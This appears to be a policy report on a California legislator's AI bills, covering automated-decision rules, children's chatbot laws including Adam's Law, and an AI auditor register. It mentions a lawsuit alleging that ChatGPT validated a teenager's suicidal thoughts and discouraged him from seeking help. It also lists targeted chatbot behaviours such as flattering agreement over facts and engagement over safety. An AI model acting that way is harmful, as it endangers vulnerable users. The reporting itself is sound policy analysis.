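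It is not yet clear whether she will remain chair in the session that opens on December 7, 2026. Rivas was still Speaker in late November, and the committee's website listed her as chair that month. Two years earlier, he announced his chairs more than three weeks after the session began, so a decision may not come until late December.

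## Technology bills: automated decisions and children's safety

Most of Bauer-Kahan's prominent bills since 2023 have dealt with technology. She has tried for four years to regulate software that helps decide who gets a job, an apartment or a loan, but none of her bills on the subject has become law. Her work on children's safety led to Adam's Law, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2026.

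She has also carried smaller technology bills. Three became law in 2024, her first year as chair of the privacy committee. AB 2885 gave state law a single definition of artificial intelligence, AB 1008 applied the state's consumer privacy law to personal information held in AI systems, and AB 1836 restricted AI replicas of dead performers. By June 2026, the Assembly had passed 13 of her bills that year. *Bauer-Kahan Advances 13 Bills to the Senate*, a release from her office reprinted by the Livermore Chamber, describes four of them in detail. They cover chatbots, the energy use of data centers, sexual images posted online without consent, and youth programs' use of children's photographs.

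### AB 331 and AB 2930

A landlord might pay a screening company for a score that predicts whether an applicant will pay the rent, and the applicant may never learn about it. If the company built the score from records that reflect past discrimination, the score can repeat that discrimination.

Under AB 331, which Bauer-Kahan introduced in 2023, a tenant-screening company and a landlord using its software would both have had to assess the software for discrimination every year. The company would have had to tell the landlord about the software's known limits, and the landlord would have had to tell applicants that it was being used. If the software alone made the decision, the landlord would also have had to offer another process where technically feasible. The Assembly Appropriations Committee held the bill that May, so it never reached a floor vote. Her campaign site nevertheless lists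 it under *Ensuring Ethical Artificial Intelligence Use* as a "First-in-Nation Anti-Discrimination Law."

She tried again in 2024 with AB 2930, which kept the basic design of assessments, notices and a ban on discriminatory systems. It passed the Assembly, and the Senate Appropriations Committee narrowed it to employment, but the session ended on August 31 without a Senate floor vote.

### AB 1018

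Her third attempt, AB 1018, came in 2025. The Service Employees International Union California and the advocacy group TechEquity Action sponsored it, according to the Senate Rules Committee's *AB 1018* (2025). The bill covered decisions about jobs, housing, education, health care, insurance, loans and government benefits.

The 2025 version would have required developers to evaluate how well their systems performed, assess their effects and submit to outside audits. Businesses and government agencies would have had to tell people about the systems they used and let people correct errors and appeal. The bill passed Bauer-Kahan's committee 9–3 and the Assembly 50–16, then cleared two Senate committees.

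The bill still had more than 70 opponents when Bauer-Kahan postponed it until 2026, in the last hours of the 2025 session. CalMatters (2025) reported that the delay would allow more time for talks with the opponents and Governor Newsom. His position was therefore probably one reason for the delay, even though he never had to decide on the bill.

The bill returned on August 21, 2026, in a much weaker form. Developers no longer had to assess their systems or pay for audits. They mainly had to keep records and give users instructions and technical information. Many of the users' duties now applied only after an "adverse outcome," such as a refusal or a significantly worse price. Users had 30 days instead of five to send certain notices.

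The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 1018*, would have required the landlord to tell applicants that he used a screening system, though a general notice on his website would have been enough. If he then rejected someone, he would have had 30 days to explain in writing how the score had affected the decision. The applicant could have asked which personal characteristics the system had measured, where the data came from and which factors had counted most, and could have appealed the decision.

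This would have helped an applicant whom the system had confused with someone else. It would have done less about discrimination, because a rejected applicant can't tell from her own file whether a system treats a whole group worse. The assessments in the earlier versions were meant to detect that.

Opponents objected mainly to the cost of compliance and the risk of lawsuits. The Orange County Business Council welcomed the 2026 amendments but still opposed the bill. Its *Automated decision systems legislation reactivated* (2026) argued that another set of state rules would discourage small and midsize firms from adopting AI, and that differing state laws would raise costs further. The cost argument was stronger against the 2025 version, which required audits, than against the amended bill, which mostly required notices and appeals. No amendment could have fully resolved the complaint about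 differing state laws, because it applies to almost any state bill on the subject.

Bauer-Kahan responded partly by making concessions in the amendments. According to her campaign site, she wants to protect people from a future in which important decisions are made "without their knowledge or consent." The final text kept the notices that this argument depends on.

The last amendments came on August 28, 2026. California's constitution requires a bill's final text to be public for 72 hours before a vote, so both houses would have had to approve the bill on August 31, the last day of the session. FastDemocracy's *Automated decision systems* lists no action after August 30, when the bill was waiting for a Senate floor vote.

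AB 1018 has died. The year 2026 was the second of a two-year session, and unfinished bills do not carry over into a new one (Alajaji, 2026, *Reflecting on Digital Rights Wins and Losses in Sacramento*). Bauer-Kahan would have to start again with a new bill.

On September 30, Newsom signed a bill that partly overlaps with Bauer-Kahan's. SB 947, Senator Jerry McNerney's "No Robo Bosses Act," bars employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or fire someone. It does not cover decisions to reject rental applicants.

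### Children's data and AB 1064

Bauer-Kahan's first AI bill for children was AB 2877 in 2024. According to her office, it would have stopped businesses from using the personal data of children 16 and under to train AI without a parent's permission. It passed her committee 11–0 and the Assembly 73–0 but did not become law.

She put a similar rule into AB 1064, the Leading Ethical AI Development for Kids Act, in 2025. The original bill went much further. Axios' *California's next AI chatbots fight* (2025) reported that it would have banned "emotionally manipulative" chatbots, social scoring and some facial recognition for children, and required developers to classify their systems by potential harm. It would also have created a state board to oversee AI products for children.

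The Senate's amendments removed most of this and left a bill about companion chatbots. Its supporters, led by the child advocacy group Common Sense Media, said Bauer-Kahan had accepted a narrower bill because of the state's budget problems. Assembly staff also mentioned opponents' objections.

The final bill barred companies from offering a companion chatbot to anyone under 18 unless it was "not foreseeably capable" of six kinds of behavior. These are set out in the California State Assembly's *AB 1064* (2025):

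1. Encouraging self-harm, suicidal thoughts, violence, drug or alcohol use, or disordered eating.
2. Offering therapy without a professional's direct supervision, or discouraging a child from seeking help.
3. Encouraging a child to harm others or break the law.
4. Having sexually explicit conversations with a child.
5. Putting agreement with the child ahead of facts or the child's safety.
6. Putting a child's continued use of the chatbot ahead of the other five rules.

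A coalition led by the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, argued that companies could comply only by banning minors from general-purpose AI. A chatbot might give a child ordinary weight-loss advice, for example, without knowing that the child had an eating disorder. The coalition also objected that companies would have to judge what was factually accurate in every conversation.

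The staff called the bill narrow because it listed only the worst behavior, but its standard could still be very hard to meet. A chatbot can answer the same question differently each time, so a company can make harmful answers rare but can hardly show that its chatbot will never give one. The bill also covered general-purpose chatbots that simulate a lasting relationship, and the staff named ChatGPT as an example.

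Bauer-Kahan replied that the bill targeted the most harmful features, such as erotica and addictive design, and would still have allowed educational tools. A simple homework program would have been allowed because it fell outside the bill's definition. But her reply did not fully answer the objection about ChatGPT, which many teenagers use for homework and personal conversations.

### The veto

Newsom vetoed AB 1064 on October 13, 2025. In his veto message, he supported the bill's aim but wrote that its broad restrictions might "unintentionally lead to a total ban" on minors' use of these products. He thought teenagers needed to learn to use AI safely, and promised to work with legislators on another bill in 2026.

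Newsom wanted that bill to build on SB 243, a milder law by Senator Steve Padilla that he had just signed. SB 243 requires companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. When a company knows a user is a minor, it must also remind the child every three hours that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break. Some child safety groups considered the law weak because a company could avoid these extra duties by not finding out a user's age.

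Bauer-Kahan said she was "sorely disappointed to see Governor Newsom side with Big Tech" over more than 150 families who had lost a child encouraged by companion AI. *Governor Newsom Signs Social Media Warning Label and Nudification Legislation*, from her office, included her statement but gave no source for the number. The bill's supporters had cited two deaths, which they called the first known cases of their kind. She was more conciliatory with Axios, saying she was open to discussing what the governor would accept.

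Newsom signed two of her other bills the same day. AB 56 requires social media platforms to show users under 18 a mental health warning for 10 seconds when they first log on, then for 30 seconds after three hours of use and every hour after that. AB 621 targets "nudify" apps, which turn ordinary photographs into fake nude images. It allows lawsuits against people who knowingly help make or distribute such images, lets public prosecutors bring cases, and raises the damages violators may have to pay.

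### From two bills to Adam's Law

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, lobbied against AB 1064, according to KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot*. After the veto, OpenAI and Common Sense Media each prepared a ballot measure on children and chatbots. CalMatters (2026) reported that OpenAI's measure largely repeated existing law, while Common Sense's added new bans.

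In January 2026 Common Sense and OpenAI merged their proposals into the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act. It called for age checks, parental controls, and bans on simulated romance and advertising aimed at children. Other advocates, who had been working with legislators such as Bauer-Kahan, complained that Common Sense had negotiated with OpenAI without them, LAist reported.

Bauer-Kahan, Padilla and Assemblymember Buffy Wicks wrote two bills together, AB 2023 in the Assembly and SB 1119 in the Senate. Both were moving through committees in April, according to the Office of Assemblymember Buffy Wicks' *Nation’s Strongest Chatbot Protections for Children Advance in California Legislature* (2026). The Assembly passed AB 2023 66 to 8. The bill included default settings for minors, parental controls, crisis procedures, outside audits and limits on the use of children's data.

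All of these also appear in the final version of SB 1119, which its authors named Adam's Law. They seem to have combined the bills by putting the shared proposals in SB 1119 rather than through a formal merger. The legislature gave the bill final approval on August 31, with votes of 39–0 in the Senate and 64–4 in the Assembly. Newsom signed it on September 10.

The law is named after Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide in 2025. His parents' lawsuit against OpenAI alleges that ChatGPT validated his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from seeking his family's help. His parents and OpenAI both supported the bill.

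OpenAI said it supported the bill mainly because it protected teenagers without cutting off their access to AI. In its letter to Newsom, OpenAI (2026) also praised legislators for trying to preserve "responsible uses of memory," the feature that lets ChatGPT draw on earlier conversations. The company had launched ChatGPT for Teens ten days earlier, with automatic protections and parental controls, so it already offered some of what the bill required. O'Leary (2026), in *OpenAI supports California's bill to advance youth AI safety*, added that further study could "improve key provisions," which suggests the company still wanted some changes.

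The letter is dated August 28. Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Tried to Lobby Gavin Newsom*, citing Politico, reports that on the same day legislators narrowed the circumstances in which families could sue. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had tried to reach Newsom that week, though a person familiar with the matter denied that they spoke directly. The timing makes it plausible that the change helped win OpenAI's support, but there is no direct evidence that the company asked for it.

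### How Adam's Law differs from AB 1064

Adam's Law replaces the one strict ban that AB 1064 relied on with a longer list of duties. *A Victory for Children*, from Senator Steve Padilla's office, summarized those duties when the bill passed.

| | AB 1064, vetoed in 2025 | Adam's Law, signed in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Age checks | Until 2027, applied only to users the company knew were children; after that, to everyone it had not reasonably determined to be an adult | Companies must determine each user's age or give everyone the children's protections |
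| Default settings | None required | No push notifications, and limits on time and on memory of past conversations; only a parent can change these |
| Crisis response | No separate procedure | Referral to crisis services, with further steps if there is an imminent threat |
| Harmful outputs | No access for children if the chatbot could foreseeably produce them | Companies must take reasonable measures to prevent them |
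| Audits | None required | Independent audits, with findings sent to the Attorney General |
| Families' right to sue | For actual harm from any violation | For actual harm from violations of the rules on crisis referrals, notices to parents, default settings or harmful outputs |

The change to the rule on harmful outputs matters most. Under AB 1064, a company could have broken the law by offering children a chatbot capable of encouraging self-harm, even if the company had worked hard to prevent this. Under Adam's Law, compliance depends on whether the company's precautions were reasonable. This largely answers the industry's complaint that AB 1064 was impossible to comply with, but it also makes it easier for companies to defend themselves after a child is hurt.

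The law is still likely to cover some general-purpose chatbots because, as Eichen and Leong (2026) point out in *Adam's Law*, a chatbot can qualify as a companion even if its maker did not design it for companionship. A company can avoid most of the law's duties by keeping minors off its service. Some may choose to do this, which would produce a smaller version of the ban that Newsom feared.

Age checks will work differently in apps and browsers. Under a 2025 law by Wicks, phones and other devices will send apps the user's age group. A chatbot in a web browser may not receive this information, in which case the company will need another method. The Attorney General's draft rules would allow companies to estimate age from a photograph of the user's face or check government identification, but not to rely on the user's own statement of age.

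According to Eichen and Leong, if a threat of self-harm is credible and imminent, a chatbot company can either notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's or give the child a direct way to reach 988 or a similar crisis line. A parent may therefore not always be told. This is less strict than the rule Lecher (2026) described in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, which would require companies to alert parents when a chatbot detected a threat of self-harm.

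No state other than California requires companion chatbot companies to assess risks to children or submit to independent child safety audits, according to *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026). California's law takes effect on January 1, 2027, but most of its duties begin on July 1, 2027, so its effects on children are still unknown.

### A register of AI auditors

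AB 1405, another of Bauer-Kahan's bills, sets rules for people who audit AI systems under state law. It stalled in the Senate Appropriations Committee in August 2025, after a state agency estimated it would cost $5 million to $10 million a year. She revived it, and Newsom signed it on September 9, 2026, a day before Adam's Law. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405*, the state must open a public register of AI auditors by January 1, 2029, and unregistered auditors may not sell these audits after that date. Auditors may not negotiate for a job with a company while auditing it or take on an audit if they have a conflict of interest. An earlier version would have barred them from working for the company for a year before and after the audit. The first audits under Adam's Law could take place before the register opens.
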